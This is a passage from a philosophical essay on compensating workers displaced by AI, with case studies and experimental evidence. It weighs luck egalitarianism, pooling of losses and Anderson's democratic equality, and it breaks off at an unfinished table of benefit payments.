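Suppose 100 people enter an occupation with the same information, each has a 30% chance of losing $50,000 through displacement, and 30 of them lose it. On Dworkin's view, those 30 bear their full losses themselves. All-luck egalitarians, who think unequal results of gambles are as unjust as unequal brute luck, would have all 100 share the $1.5 million loss equally, at $15,000 each, because they all made the same choice. The other 70 would each pay $15,000 into a pool, and the 30 would receive $35,000 each.

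Segall coined the name "all-luck egalitarianism" without endorsing the view. Knight defends it, most recently in a 2025 book that Duff, in *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*, calls radical and innovative. Knight defines option luck as the outcome of a choice minus its expected outcome. Each of the 100 workers had an expected loss of $15,000, so a worker who loses $50,000 has $35,000 of bad luck, and one who loses nothing has $15,000 of good luck. If this luck were removed, people's losses would still depend on their choices. Each of these workers would bear $15,000, while someone who picked an occupation with a 5% risk of the same $50,000 loss would bear $2,500.

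Knight's main argument concerns bets that nobody sensible would refuse. Suppose two people can each take 100 units for certain, or a gamble with a 95% chance of 200 and a 5% chance of 100. Both gamble, and one ends up with twice as much as the other. By Dworkin's definition the difference is option luck, so it should stand. But Dworkin lets such differences stand because one person took a risk the other declined, or because both wanted a life with gambling in it. Here both made the same choice, and even someone who hates risk would have taken the bet, so it is hard to see why one of them should have less.

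Most workers are not offered anything this good, and few of them want the risk for its own sake. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a risk a gamble proper if the person taking it prefers it to getting its average result for certain, and a quasi-gamble if she would prefer the average result. Most of the 100 workers would probably accept a certain loss of $15,000 to avoid a 30% chance of losing $50,000. They are quasi-gamblers, who put up with the risk because it comes with the work.

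One could therefore pool the losses of quasi-gamblers and let gamblers proper keep their winnings and bear their losses. Knight rejects this compromise, partly because it fails when the losers are quasi-gamblers and the winners are gamblers proper. The losers would then be owed compensation, but the winners would be entitled to keep the money that could pay for it. The compromise would also be hard to administer, since anyone who had just lost her job could say that she had never liked risk.

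Knight also gives an example close to Carla's. Steve became a steelworker a couple of decades ago, knowing that he might well be made redundant, and his plant may now close. Knight thinks that refusing him retraining because he foresaw this would be contrary to the spirit of equality. Most people would probably agree, but Steve's other job opportunities carried similar risks, so on Sandbu's view most of his loss is brute luck, and one can help him without pooling the results of gambles. Carla's case is a better test because she had a much safer option.

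### What people who want to gamble could say

Dworkin objects that pooling denies people who like risk the life they prefer. This is convincing about casinos, since roulette is hardly worth playing if everybody leaves with the average result. Fleurbaey considers taxing everyone who does something risky to compensate the unlucky. He finds such a tax not unreasonable for mountaineering, but thinks it would amount to a ban on small bets.

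Translation is more like mountaineering than roulette, because a translator who pays into a displacement fund can still translate, just as a climber who pays into a rescue fund can still climb. Dworkin's reply is stronger in the case of someone who joins a start-up for the shares, because the chance of a fortune is part of what attracts her.

Knight denies that equality favours letting the winner keep the money, even in a casino. He accepts that few people want the state to intervene when two friends bet heavily and one loses, but he thinks other values explain this, such as the benefits of letting people take risks in business. A simpler explanation is that the friends agreed to the bet, so the loser would break his word by asking for his money back. Carla made no such agreement with the translators who kept their work.

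### Who should be in the pool

Pooling losses within an occupation works only if some of its members keep their jobs. Suppose new software has a 30% chance of displacing all 100 workers at once, and otherwise nobody loses anything. If it displaces them, each loses $50,000 and none can help the others. Knight (2013), in *Egalitarian Justice and Expected Value*, argues that the whole community should share bad option luck, because it would be unfair for gamblers as a group to end up worse off than non-gamblers through bad luck. The community would then owe each displaced worker $35,000. If the software never came, each worker would owe the community $15,000. Few workers would expect to owe money for keeping their jobs, and it would be hard to collect.

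All-luck egalitarianism would leave Carla with part of her loss. In the earlier example, displacement costs $100,000, and the risk is 40% in translation and 5% in nursing. Every translator would bear $40,000, whether or not she lost her work, and every nurse would bear $5,000. Carla would therefore receive $60,000 and end up $35,000 worse off than a nurse, which is the amount her choice added to her expected loss. Under the earlier calculation, which divides each actual loss in proportion to the added risk, she would bear $87,500 and translators who kept their work would pay nothing. Both methods charge translators an average of $35,000 for choosing the riskier job, but the second places the whole charge on those who are displaced.

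One difficulty is that nobody knew the odds. If the best estimates in 2025 put a translator's risk anywhere from 30% to 90%, Carla's share would be between $30,000 and $90,000. Knight's standard is what a person was warranted in expecting, which at least avoids a sharp cut-off between foreseeable and unforeseeable risks. If Ana had reason in 2004 to expect only a 2% risk, she would bear $2,000 of the same loss. But the amount Carla received would depend on which forecast an official trusted, and the official could defend many different figures.

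### Pooling announced in advance

The translators who kept their work might also object that nobody told them in 2025 that they would have to pay $40,000 each. Vallentyne takes this kind of objection seriously, but he does not agree with Dworkin that gamblers should bear their own losses. He sees no reason to treat pre-tax gains and losses as especially just, and he thinks governments may change them, provided they announce the new rules publicly before people choose.

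In Vallentyne's example, people can stay at home and have 7 units each, or search for water, with an 80% chance of finding 10 units and a 20% chance of finding nothing. Searching yields 8 units on average, but people are cautious, so everyone stays at home. The government then announces that it will tax each successful searcher 2 units and give each unsuccessful one 8. For every 100 searchers, 80 pay 160 units in total, which is what the other 20 need. Everyone searches and ends up with 8 units instead of 7. Vallentyne thinks justice requires a scheme like this when it improves everyone's prospects. He thinks justice would rule it out if running it cost so much that everyone's prospects got worse.

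Similarly, if people avoid useful occupations because the work may not last, a pool could make them willing to enter. Some translators will be needed for years even if most are not, and somebody has to take the risk of training. But the pool can only encourage people if they know about it when they choose an occupation. Taxing Carla's colleagues in 2026 cannot influence what they did in 2025, and it disrupts plans they made under the old rules.

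Vallentyne would therefore give Carla whatever benefits the public rules promised in 2025. A government could pay her more, but if she and the nurse started with equal opportunities, it would have to pay the nurse the same extra amount. It could still announce a more generous scheme for people who choose an occupation from now on. Vallentyne's approach is a reasonable way to treat people who planned around the rules, though it makes Carla's claim depend heavily on whether legislators had addressed the problem before she started work.

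### What should follow from a choice

Pooling is one answer to the question of what consequences choices should have. Serena Olsaretti argues in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009) that any theory of justice needs a principle of stakes to answer this question. Showing that Carla was responsible for choosing translation does not establish what consequences that choice should have for her.

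*What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* (Albertsen and Nielsen, 2020) discusses Zofia Stemplowska's example of people who arrive late for work. Their employer could sack them, dock their pay, or make them work twice the minutes they missed. All of these penalties hold people responsible for being late, so responsibility alone can't settle which one the employer should use. In Knight's example, Tony's lateness was certain to cost him his job, but only because his employer had chosen to sack people for being late.

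The size of Carla's loss also depends on rules that other people made, so the same choice could have led to a smaller loss. With unemployment benefits as generous as Norway's, she would have lost much less in her first year out of work. If the law had required software firms to pay for the translations they trained on, she might have received some money from the technology that replaced her.

A defender of premise 4 could reply that workers know they are entering a market, so they should accept whatever they gain or lose in it. That is a principle of stakes, but it needs an argument. Dworkin's was that people should give up as much as their way of life takes from others. Carla's choice may have taken something from others, for instance if a hospital went without a nurse, but there is no reason to expect their loss to equal hers. When software replaced her, her former customers got their translations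 more cheaply. Anyone who rejects the market's stakes as too high can still think that responsible choices should make some difference to what people get, because, as the political philosopher Gideon Elford points out, rejecting one principle of stakes does not mean giving up egalitarianism that is sensitive to responsibility.

### Forfeiting a claim and having a good choice

T. M. Scanlon's work on choice suggests a way to decide how much a person should stand to lose from a risky choice. In "The Significance of Choice", a lecture published in 1988, he considers why someone who chose a risk may have no complaint when it goes badly. The forfeiture view, as he calls it, is that she gave up her claim by choosing the risk when she could have avoided it. Scanlon instead explains this by the value of having a choice. People have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own decisions,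 if they can decide under good conditions. When others have given someone a good opportunity to avoid a harm, they may have done as much for her as she can reasonably ask.

In one of Scanlon's examples, a town has to move hazardous waste. Officials fence the site and warn people to stay away. Suppose two residents are exposed: one read the warning and climbed the fence out of curiosity, and the other never heard about the danger despite the officials' efforts. On the forfeiture view, only the curious resident has lost his claim. For Scanlon, both residents' claims depend on whether the town took enough care to protect people. If a stronger fence would have cost very little, even the curious resident may have a claim.

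On the forfeiture view, Carla lost her claim when she turned down the nursing place knowing the risk. On Scanlon's view, the warnings and the nursing place are things others did for her, and we have to ask whether they should have done more. She had a better opportunity than Dev, who had no safer offer. But if insuring people like her against most of the loss would cost each taxpayer a few dollars a year, warning them is probably not enough. AI had displaced relatively few workers by late 2026, so this insurance may well be cheap.

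On Scanlon's view, widespread displacement could weaken each worker's claim by making protection more expensive, but it would also strengthen that claim by leaving workers fewer safe occupations to choose from. Carla's classmate, who never read about AI, would have roughly the same claim as Carla, since others gave her the same opportunities. People would then have no reason to avoid the news to protect their compensation.

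### The harshness objection

If premise 4 is true of occupations, it should also be true of other avoidable risks. Fleurbaey's 1995 example of a motorcyclist, Bert, which Albertsen and Nielsen quote, suggests that it is not. Bert rides without his helmet, which the law requires him to wear, because he likes the wind in his hair. He ignores his mother's warning, rides carelessly and crashes. He has no health insurance and will die without an expensive operation. Premise 4 implies that he should bear the result because he took a foreseeable and avoidable risk, but almost everyone thinks a hospital should operate.

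Some luck egalitarians accept the harsh conclusion and question the intuition behind the objection. They point out that if an ambulance crew could save either a reckless driver or the pedestrian he hit, many people would want it to save the pedestrian. That suggests responsibility matters when there isn't enough help for everyone, but it doesn't show that the crew may drive past Bert when nobody else needs them.

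Philosophers more often add another value to luck egalitarianism. Segall adds a concern for people's basic needs, and Arneson gives extra weight to helping whoever is worst off. On these views, the added value, not equality, gives a reason to operate on Bert. Vallentyne argues more practically that treating everyone may be cheaper than finding out who is at fault for their own illness. If universal treatment improves everyone's prospects, luck egalitarians can support it without adding another value.

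All-luck egalitarianism compensates Bert to the extent that his injuries were worse than he could have expected. Albertsen and Nielsen imagine Bullet Bob, who makes a career of Russian roulette with bullets so thin that they usually maim the loser instead of killing him. Bob could expect to be badly hurt, so he would receive little. A worker who spent her savings training for an occupation that was 95% certain to disappear would be in a similar position, though with much less at stake. Protecting her from poverty would require a guaranteed minimum as well as a pool that shares losses from bad luck.

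Albertsen and Nielsen point out that people who call luck egalitarianism harsh may be objecting to different things. If they object that Bert will die, a guaranteed minimum solves the problem. That minimum would also give Carla food, housing and medical care whatever she chose. Luck egalitarians can accept it and still leave her with the whole $100,000 loss, because the argument from choice is only against compensating her, not against giving her basic help.

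The objection helps Carla more if the problem is that Bert's penalty is out of proportion to what he did. Fleurbaey remarks that society treats criminals' injuries because it doesn't consider physical harm an appropriate penalty. Carla broke no law and endangered nobody, and $100,000 is a lot to lose for choosing the riskier of two ordinary jobs. Elizabeth Anderson also objects that abandoning people like Bert fails to treat them with equal respect.

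What counts as a proportionate loss depends on what we compare it with. Carla might bear about $35,000 if her share is proportionate to the risk she added, or nothing if it is proportionate to her fault.

### Whether an innocent choice can cost someone her claim

Eyal defends the second answer. In his main example, fire threatens several houses, and a baby is crying in one of them. A man he calls Hero puts out the fire at his neighbour's house first, saves the baby, and loses his own empty house. Another neighbour hears the baby but runs to protect his own house, which burns anyway. The government rebuilds the second man's house because he tried to save it, and gives Hero nothing because he chose to let his own house burn. Hero chose freely and knew the risk, but the result is plainly unfair to him.

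Eyal concludes that a choice can justify a disadvantage only if it was culpable, meaning free and at least somewhat wrong. He finds the same idea in criminal law. Careful and reckless drivers both choose to drive, knowing they might hurt someone, but only the reckless driver deserves severe punishment for hurting someone.

There is nothing wrong with translating, but Carla might still lose part of her claim if it was wrong to gamble on that occupation. Eyal thinks most gambling is slightly wrong, because gamblers hope to become richer than people who didn't gamble, without sharing their winnings. Someone who enters a lucrative occupation that she expects to collapse, hoping to make a fortune first, might be culpable in this way. Eyal's reason for criticizing gamblers does not apply to Carla, who wanted to translate and had no prospect of a fortune.

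He also thinks it can be wrong to run a risk that would be very expensive for society and easy for the person to avoid. Carla's choice to become a translator and refuse the nursing place does not look wrong on these grounds unless the cost of helping people like her is enormous. Retraining for a different career is a lot to ask, and her choice burdens taxpayers only if they owe her compensation, which is the question at issue.

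The main problem for Eyal is that people can give up money innocently. A woman who donates half her savings to charity has done nothing wrong, yet nobody thinks the state must refund her. Eyal replies that she waived her claim to the money, and that refunds would destroy philanthropy and invite people to give away public funds without limit. He still thinks her loss involves some injustice, and supports this by imagining a generous organ donor who recovers completely. We are glad that the donor's generosity didn't harm her, but we can be glad without thinking that such harm would have been an injustice.

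Eyal's view also leaves out the nurse, who gave up translating to be safer. She can fairly object if her taxes help to restore all of Carla's income, even though Carla did nothing wrong. But her objection does not justify leaving Carla with a $100,000 loss. Choosing the safer job reduced the nurse's expected loss by $35,000, so charging every translator that amount would make them pay for the extra risk.

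The nurse might reply that she would have become a translator on those terms. A 40% chance of losing $100,000 frightened her, but she might have been willing to pay a guaranteed $35,000 to do work she loved. She can fairly complain if the government offers those terms only after she has trained as a nurse. People who choose an occupation after the government announces the scheme would not have this complaint.

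## How people divide losses from chance and choice

Carla, the nurse and the translators who kept their work all stand to gain or lose from how the loss is divided, so none of them is a neutral judge. Economists have tried to find out what neutral judges would do by letting some people win or lose real money, by chance or partly by choice. A "spectator", who has no stake in the result, then divides the money between two of these people.

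### Sharing with people who took the same risk

In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden gave participants a series of choices between a safe option and a gamble, then paired them and pooled each pair's earnings. After learning what both people had chosen and how it had turned out, participants decided how to distribute the total. As Tinghög, Andersson and Västfjäll (2017) report in *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?*, most were willing to redistribute between lucky and unlucky risk-takers, but not between risk-takers and people who had chosen the safe option. The researchers called this position choice egalitarianism.

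Suppose the safe option pays 100 tokens and the gamble pays 300 or nothing. If a winner and a loser form a pair, a choice egalitarian gives them 150 each. If a gambler is paired with someone who played safe, a choice egalitarian lets both keep what they earned, so the gambler ends up with 300 or nothing and the other person with 100.

Choice egalitarians would therefore have the translators who kept their work share Carla's loss, much as all-luck egalitarians would, but they would take nothing from the nurse. They accept premise 4 when comparing Carla with the nurse but reject it when comparing her with a luckier translator. If most voters think this way, they may accept a fund that translators pay into but resist paying for the same benefits through general taxes.

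Not everyone thinks this way. Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 2,152 participants for *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, using the payoffs in the example above. Each spectator made between 35 and 45 decisions, which allowed the researchers to sort spectators by the rule they seemed to follow. When a computer draw settled the gamble, the two largest groups were choice egalitarians and libertarians, who together made up more than 60% of spectators. Others equalized every time, whatever anyone had chosen. The libertarians never redistributed, and they were the only group that consistently left losers with the whole loss.

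Tinghög and colleagues tested whether people divide money differently when a gamble could have been declined. In one version of their experiment, a coin toss gave each participant 150 Swedish kronor or nothing. In the other, participants could take 50 kronor for certain instead of the toss. Before the toss, all participants decided how they would divide another 100 kronor with an anonymous partner if the partner won, and if the partner lost. The 226 participants gave more to losers and less to winners when the toss was compulsory than when it was optional.

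That is Dworkin's distinction between brute luck and option luck. The gamble was worth 75 kronor on average, 50% more than the safe payment, so taking it was hardly reckless, but people who chose it and lost still received less. Eyal, who thinks only culpable choices can justify a disadvantage, would find that unfair. The difference was smaller among people who had not faced the toss, which the researchers take as a sign of self-serving bias in those who had. But even these outsiders could keep whatever they did not give away, so it is hard to separate their sense of fairness from their generosity.

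### Losses the choice did not cause

Under Premise 4, people are responsible for the risks they chose to take. Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen (2015) found in *Luck, choice and responsibility* that many people go further. In their laboratory experiments, two people could each lose money through bad luck they could insure against or through bad luck they could do nothing about. Spectators decided whether to equalize the same pair's earnings or leave them alone in each of 11 possible scenarios.

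Some spectators equalized everything and some equalized nothing, but many followed a rule in between. Like luck egalitarians, they were more willing to help when uncontrollable luck had caused the low income. But their decision also depended on what the person had done about the avoidable risk, even though the two risks were independent. Someone who had declined insurance could go without help for a loss that the insurance would not have prevented. Tinghög and colleagues compare this to holding smokers more responsible than non-smokers for an illness that smoking did not cause.

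Suppose Carla and the nurse both catch a disease unrelated to their work, and neither can earn for a year. A spectator of this kind might help the nurse and refuse Carla because she had picked the riskier occupation, although nothing in the argument from choice supports that. People could judge her displacement in the same way. Part of her loss may come from a shortage of other jobs that no warning had mentioned, and people who know she ignored the warnings about translation may hold her responsible for that part too.

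One could defend these spectators as rewarding prudence, with buying insurance as evidence of it, but compensation would then depend on a person's character, which is a different principle from making her bear the results of her choices. The design may also exaggerate how strict people are. Spectators could only equalize earnings or leave them unchanged, so anyone who wanted to give the uninsured person slightly less than full help had to choose between full help and none.

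### Choices that made no difference

Vallentyne's travellers could not change their odds of being struck by lightning, and Dev had no reasonable alternative to the call centre. *Choice and personal responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people excuse those who lose in situations like these.

Researchers recruited workers on an online platform, then held a lottery that gave each worker an equal chance of receiving $8 or nothing. In the basic version, the workers made no choice. In the "nominal choice" version, they picked the colour of the ball that would pay out, which did not change their odds. In the "forced choice" version, they chose between the lottery and 25 cents. Across all versions of the experiment, 5,757 members of the Norwegian public then acted as spectators. Each saw one winner and one loser from the same version and could transfer any part of the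 winner's money to the loser. The researchers had earlier run the three versions with 422 students, for larger sums.

| Version | Public: split equally | Public: gave the loser nothing | Students: split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | 78% | 5% | 63% |
| Nominal choice | 61% | 11% | 42% |
| Forced choice | 58% | 17% | 47% |

Most of the public still split the money equally in every version, so a majority would apparently compensate Dev in full. But a sizeable minority split it less equally when the loser had made a choice, even though the loser had no reason to choose differently. Even when refusing the lottery paid nothing or cost the worker 25 cents, spectators left much larger gaps between winners and losers than when nobody had chosen anything.

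The evidence suggests that the effect did not arise because spectators mistakenly thought a clever worker could guess the right colour. About 82% of spectators in the nominal choice version said that the workers had no control over their earnings, the same share as in the version with no choice, and the effect was about as large among these spectators. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected. When asked to explain their decisions, 35% of the students in the nominal choice version and 42% in the forced choice version referred to the workers' choices.

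Among students, the effect appeared only in men and was concentrated on the political right. In the much larger public sample, it appeared in both men and women, and on both the left and the right. Only supporters of Norway's most left-wing party showed no clear effect.

These results matter for the philosophical argument because philosophers often appeal to shared reactions. The harshness objection, for example, relies on almost everyone thinking that a hospital should operate on Bert. If common reactions are evidence in his case, it would be arbitrary to ignore them here. But a reaction is only a starting point, and this one is hard to justify. In the forced choice version, the winner and the loser both chose the lottery. In the nominal choice version, both picked a colour without knowing which would win. Their choices cannot explain why one should have $8 and the other nothing.

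It is reasonable to say that two friends who bet have agreed to the result, but a worker in the nominal choice version could not refuse the lottery. The experiment shows that some voters may hold Dev responsible for taking the only job he could get, but it gives no reason to think they would be right.

### Whether someone let the worker down

People also care about who or what caused a loss. Bortolotti and colleagues compared two versions of their gamble that differed only in this respect. In both, either the person who took the risk and a third party got 300 tokens each, or the risk-taker got nothing and the third party got 600. A computer draw determined the outcome in one version, while in the other the third party decided whether to share the money or keep it all.

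Spectators then divided money between two risk-takers, or between a risk-taker and someone who had avoided the risk. They left between 15% and 20% less inequality when a third party had made the decision. The most common type of spectator in that version, at 32%, was what the researchers call the insurer. Insurers compensate people who lose a gamble because of chance or somebody else, even at the expense of a person who avoided the risk, so they reject premise 4. A follow-up study indicated that uncertainty about what the third party would do could not explain the result. The researchers attribute it to a feeling that trust should be repaid.

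Spectators could not collect from the third party who had kept everything, though that was the obvious person to charge, so the money came from the other participant in the pair. In Carla's case, this would be like taxing the nurse because Carla's employer broke a promise. The spectators' decisions therefore show how much they wanted to help the loser, but give little evidence of who they thought should pay.

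Displacement by AI can resemble either version. An agency lets its translators down if it assures them that their jobs are safe, then replaces them with software and keeps the savings. If thousands of customers gradually discover that free software is good enough, no one in particular has let the translators down, and people may be less sympathetic. Bortolotti and colleagues cite an experiment by Yusof and Sartor in which spectators accepted more inequality from market luck than from brute luck, even though workers could control neither. Ana has a strong claim to compensation on luck egalitarian grounds, but many people may see her loss as an ordinary market outcome.

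### Support for workers who lose jobs to technology

Laboratory gambles leave out most of what people know about real layoffs. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) asked Americans in online surveys what the government should do about layoffs caused by technological change, a shift in demand, bad management or one of three kinds of outsourcing abroad. Respondents could choose no action, payments to the workers, or protection against imports.

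Di Tella and Rodrik found that support for government action generally rose sharply when people read about one of these shocks, but most of the increase was in support for protection against imports. Bad management was the only cause, technological change included, that made people want larger payments to the workers. This fits the results of Bortolotti and colleagues, since losses from bad management involve managers failing their workers, unlike losses from new technology.

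These survey results give little reason to expect that sympathy for displaced workers will lead to compensation. Tariffs, which can help a steelworker whose employer faces foreign competition, will do little for a translator whose customers use software. However, the surveys took place before ChatGPT, when most people associated technological change with factories and offices where other people worked. Views may also depend on how job losses are presented. Hillary Clinton supporters who read about a trade shock became as protectionist as Donald Trump supporters who had not read about one.

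Even the layout of a question can change people's answers a great deal. In *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game*, Telle and Tjøtta added an explicit option not to redistribute, although spectators could already leave the money alone. The share who left it alone rose from 12.3% to 38.0%. The Norwegian figures therefore don't establish that 58% of voters would fully compensate workers like Dev. The evidence that choice matters to people is more reliable because it comes from comparisons between versions with the same layout.

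Voters would also have to judge displaced workers without knowing their histories, whereas spectators in the experiments usually know exactly what each person chose. A taxpayer who hears that a translator has lost her work doesn't know whether she started in 2004 or 2025, or what else she could have done. In *Fairness and limited information* (Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden, 2022), spectators saw what two workers had earned but not how much of the difference was due to performance or luck. Most thought that better performance deserved more pay, and with full information a large majority agreed on how to divide the money. With limited information they disagreed much more, because some treated high earnings as proof of good work while others largely ignored earnings.

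Two voters who would both compensate Ana and refuse Carla could still disagree about compensating displaced translators. One might assume that a translator who lost her income must have ignored the warnings, while the other assumes that she was probably unlucky. Since they already agree on the principle, telling them how many displaced workers entered their occupations before the warnings appeared might do more to narrow their disagreement than arguing further about responsibility.

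People may also underestimate bad luck that affected workers long before they lost their jobs. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) compared luck that directly changed workers' earnings with luck that made it easier for one worker to earn more. Spectators redistributed less when luck gave one worker an advantage, apparently because they did not appreciate how much a small head start can affect the result. Voters may therefore notice that Carla chose the riskier occupation but give little weight to any help the nurse had from her parents.

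## Democratic equality and guaranteed security

Elizabeth Anderson thinks the state should not ask when displaced translators started or what else they could have done, though voters who want to treat them according to their choices would need to know this. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that egalitarians should aim to end oppression, in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, rather than correct for bad luck. Under her alternative, democratic equality, all law-abiding citizens keep the means to live as equals throughout their lives, however imprudently they have behaved. In *How Should Egalitarians Cope with Market Risks?*, Anderson (2008) extends this view to risks such as losing a job.

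### From making a choice to bearing its cost

Anderson mainly argues against the principle that a person who is attributively responsible for her conduct is also substantively responsible for its consequences for her. Premise 4 is narrower, since it covers only foreseeable and avoidable risks, but it also bases what a person must bear on what she chose.

Anderson thinks this step seems obvious only because "responsible" can mean either that Carla's choice was her own or that nobody else has to help with her loss. The first claim doesn't establish the second. Anderson adds that people are responsible for their choices but not for the luck that follows.

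Two arguments might still connect the claims. The first, Dworkin's, is that people who like risk must be free to live with it. Anderson replies that this counts only against insuring people fully, which nobody proposes. Sweden, for example, has generous social insurance, yet in 2006 it had five of the 525 richest people in the world. The second argument is that people choose more carefully when they bear their own losses. Anderson answers that this cannot justify rules under which even the most prudent people risk disaster. Ana's sensible choice in 2004 did not protect her.

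### Why a job is not a lottery ticket

Dworkin compares market gambles to lottery tickets. Anderson agrees that people who buy losing tickets should bear the loss, but she thinks an unregulated labour market differs from a lottery in three ways: not everyone can decline to take part, people can lose more than they staked, and others need them to take part.

Most people have to work, so they cannot avoid the risks of the labour market. This supports Dev's case much more than Carla's, because Dev had only one offer. A defender of Dworkin's comparison could say that Carla had to gamble on some occupation but could have chosen a different one.

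The lack of a limit on losses matters for all four workers. Someone who spends $5 on a ticket can lose only $5, and an investor normally cannot lose more than she paid for her shares. A displaced worker may lose her income, then her health insurance, her savings and her home, because each loss makes the next more likely. Carla knew she might lose her work as a translator, but it is much less clear that she agreed to risk bankruptcy.

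However, this is a reason to limit losses, not to compensate people in full. If the law ensured that no displaced worker lost more than $20,000, taking a job would be much more like buying a ticket with a known price, and it would be easier to justify letting Carla bear a $20,000 loss. Anderson could accept this, since she thinks markets cannot work unless people face some risk.

### Work that other people need

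The philosopher Eric Rakowski applies the idea of option luck more strictly than most. He holds that police officers, miners and fishermen have no claim to publicly funded medical care if they get hurt, because they chose dangerous work. As Anderson points out, this implies that a wounded conscript could claim disability payments but a wounded volunteer could not.

Anderson tests such rules with G. A. Cohen's idea that a justification must still be convincing when the people who benefit give it to the people who lose. By this test, a man eating fish could not convincingly tell an injured fisherman that nobody owes him anything because he chose to go to sea, since the diner wanted somebody to go. Anderson regards the economy as a joint project in which consumers commission other people to do the work. If consumers then refuse to share the cost of the risks, she writes in her later paper, they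 "discard people after using them". She gives the same answer to the complaint that it is unfair to make others pay for one's choices.

The argument is harder to apply to work that AI is about to make unnecessary. A fisherman gets hurt while serving his customers, whereas Ana lost her work because her customers stopped needing her. They could tell her, without obvious unfairness, that they paid for every translation and never promised to order more.

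Anderson's closest example is disaster relief near the San Andreas fault. She thinks other Americans should help pay for it, because people live there partly to produce what the rest of the country buys from California. If citizens decide that a region has become too expensive to support, they may stop production there, but they must help the residents relocate. By the same reasoning, customers may switch to software, but they should help translators move into other work. This supports giving Ana retraining and an income while she retrains, but not her old income until she retires.

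Ana and Ben have strong claims of this kind. Customers relied on Ana's translations for two decades, and employers wanted people like Ben to learn to code. Carla's claim is weaker. People still needed human translators in 2025, but if the work was going to last only another year or two, they needed experienced translators rather than beginners planning a forty-year career.

Even so, Anderson would not leave Carla without help. She considers rich people who build holiday homes in disaster-prone places. She would not replace their luxurious houses, because nobody commissioned them to live there, but she would give them enough to get back on their feet. A government may ban such building, or tax it to cover the extra cost of relief, but it may not let people build at their own risk and then abandon them. Similarly, a government that expects translation to disappear could close the training courses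 but could not leave the last graduates destitute.

Some luck egalitarians accept part of this argument. Markovits (2008), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Political Solidarity*, agrees that people who care for relatives without pay should not bear the full cost, because the market gives them much less than their work is worth to others. He is less convinced that the argument protects people who build on flood plains. If the risk-adjusted returns from an activity already match its value to society, he sees no similar mistake in letting the losers bear their losses. This test probably counts against Carla. By 2025, software could do much of a translator's work, so customers may have paid her roughly what her work was worth to them.

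Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) argues that the state should top up the pay of people whose work is worth more to society than the market pays them. That would help carers, whose work people still need, but not translators whose work they no longer need. The argument from needed work therefore gives displaced workers a good claim to help moving into other work, but a much weaker claim to their former income.

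### Officials judging people's choices

If compensation depends on responsibility, officials have to decide what each person is responsible for. Anderson gives the example of a man who started smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. To decide whether the state should pay for his treatment, officials would have to consider how stressful combat was, what his fellow soldiers expected of him, and whether he should have tried harder to quit after the war. She thinks such questions invade people's privacy and reward those who can tell the best story about being helpless.

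Anderson later directs this objection mainly at theories that reward people for how prudently they chose, given the difficulties they faced. She says it does not defeat theories that leave people with the results of their voluntary market choices. But the argument from choice requires similar inquiries. An official who applied its premises would have to find out what Carla had read in 2025 and whether Dev had a good reason for not moving to another city.

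Officials could avoid some of these questions by judging groups instead of individuals. The economist John Roemer proposes setting a different standard of responsible conduct for each social group, based on the disadvantages its members face. Anderson objects that this would give official approval to stereotypes and encourage groups to present themselves as less capable than others. If the state expected less foresight from early school-leavers than from graduates, Dev might receive more money, but the state would also be officially judging that people like him can't plan ahead.

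Dev's position is awkward even without group standards, because his excuse is one of the best of the four but would be the most humiliating to make. Markovits discusses Jonathan Wolff's argument that some benefits require people to admit shameful things about themselves, such as that they cannot find work when others find it easily. Dev's claim depends on having had no reasonable alternative, so he would have to prove that no other employer wanted him.

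Ana might also find compensation insulting because it implies that she has little to offer. Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that sends cheques to people with few marketable talents, along with a letter explaining how little they have to offer. Markovits replies that luck egalitarians use "talent" to mean only what other people will pay for a skill, not its true worth. A brilliant poet, for example, may earn almost nothing. A letter telling Ana that demand for her skill had collapsed would be accurate and need not insult her.

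Knight compares questions about responsibility to an insurer's requirement that claimants tell the truth. He argues that honest claimants have suffered bad luck that could have happened to anyone, so nobody has grounds to look down on them. He would not pay compensation where the stigma would harm people more than the money would help them.

How intrusive a scheme is depends on what officials must ask. Asking a worker when she entered an occupation is no more intrusive than asking what she earned last year. Asking why she turned down a nursing course is much more intrusive, but officials need the answer to judge whether nursing was a reasonable alternative. Anderson's objection is therefore strongest against the part of the argument from choice that protects workers like Dev.

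### Limits on how far incomes can fall or rise

Anderson proposes a set of range constraints. A minimum wage, for example, sets the lowest pay any job may offer without deciding who gets the lowest-paid jobs. Within these limits, markets determine what people earn, so luck plays a large part. She accepts this because prices have to respond to changes nobody could foresee. If translators' pay never fell, people would go on training for work that software could do. But she thinks governments can narrow the range of incomes considerably without losing the information that prices provide. If taxes and benefits reduced the gap between nurses' and translators' incomes from $15,000 to $8,000, students could still see which occupation had a greater need for workers.

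At a minimum, everyone needs enough to avoid living at someone else's mercy. A displaced worker with no income may have to stay with a violent partner or accept whatever an employer demands. She also needs enough to appear in public without shame, and this amount rises as other people become richer. Anderson therefore sets the minimum well above subsistence, quoting Adam Smith's remark that a labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear without a linen shirt, although nobody needs linen to survive.

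In her earlier paper, she would normally require people to work for an income if they are able to work and can find a job. She also regards unemployment insurance as a poor substitute for a job, because participating in production is an important part of living as an equal. If AI left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, making the income conditional on work would be unfair, and money would not replace everything people had lost.

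Anderson also wants limits in the middle of the income distribution, for two reasons. Insurance that covers most of the population prevents poverty without singling out the poor. It also helps to keep a large middle class. Without one, society might divide into rich and poor groups unwilling to pay for each other's benefits. Protection stops above a middling income, because the public has no interest in saving a banker from living on average pay.

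Very high incomes are a problem because they buy political influence, positions of command and social status, not because they buy luxury. People rich enough to protect themselves from the risks that everyone else faces also have little reason to support social insurance. This case for limiting top incomes would be stronger if AI made the owners of a few software companies extremely rich while displacing workers.

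### What the four workers would receive

Suppose a government pays displaced workers 70% of the first $30,000 of their former annual pay and 30% of the next $30,000. It ignores anything above $60,000 and lets nobody's payment fall below $24,000. With some invented salaries, the four workers would receive these amounts while they had no other income:

| Worker | Former pay | Annual payment | Share of former pay |
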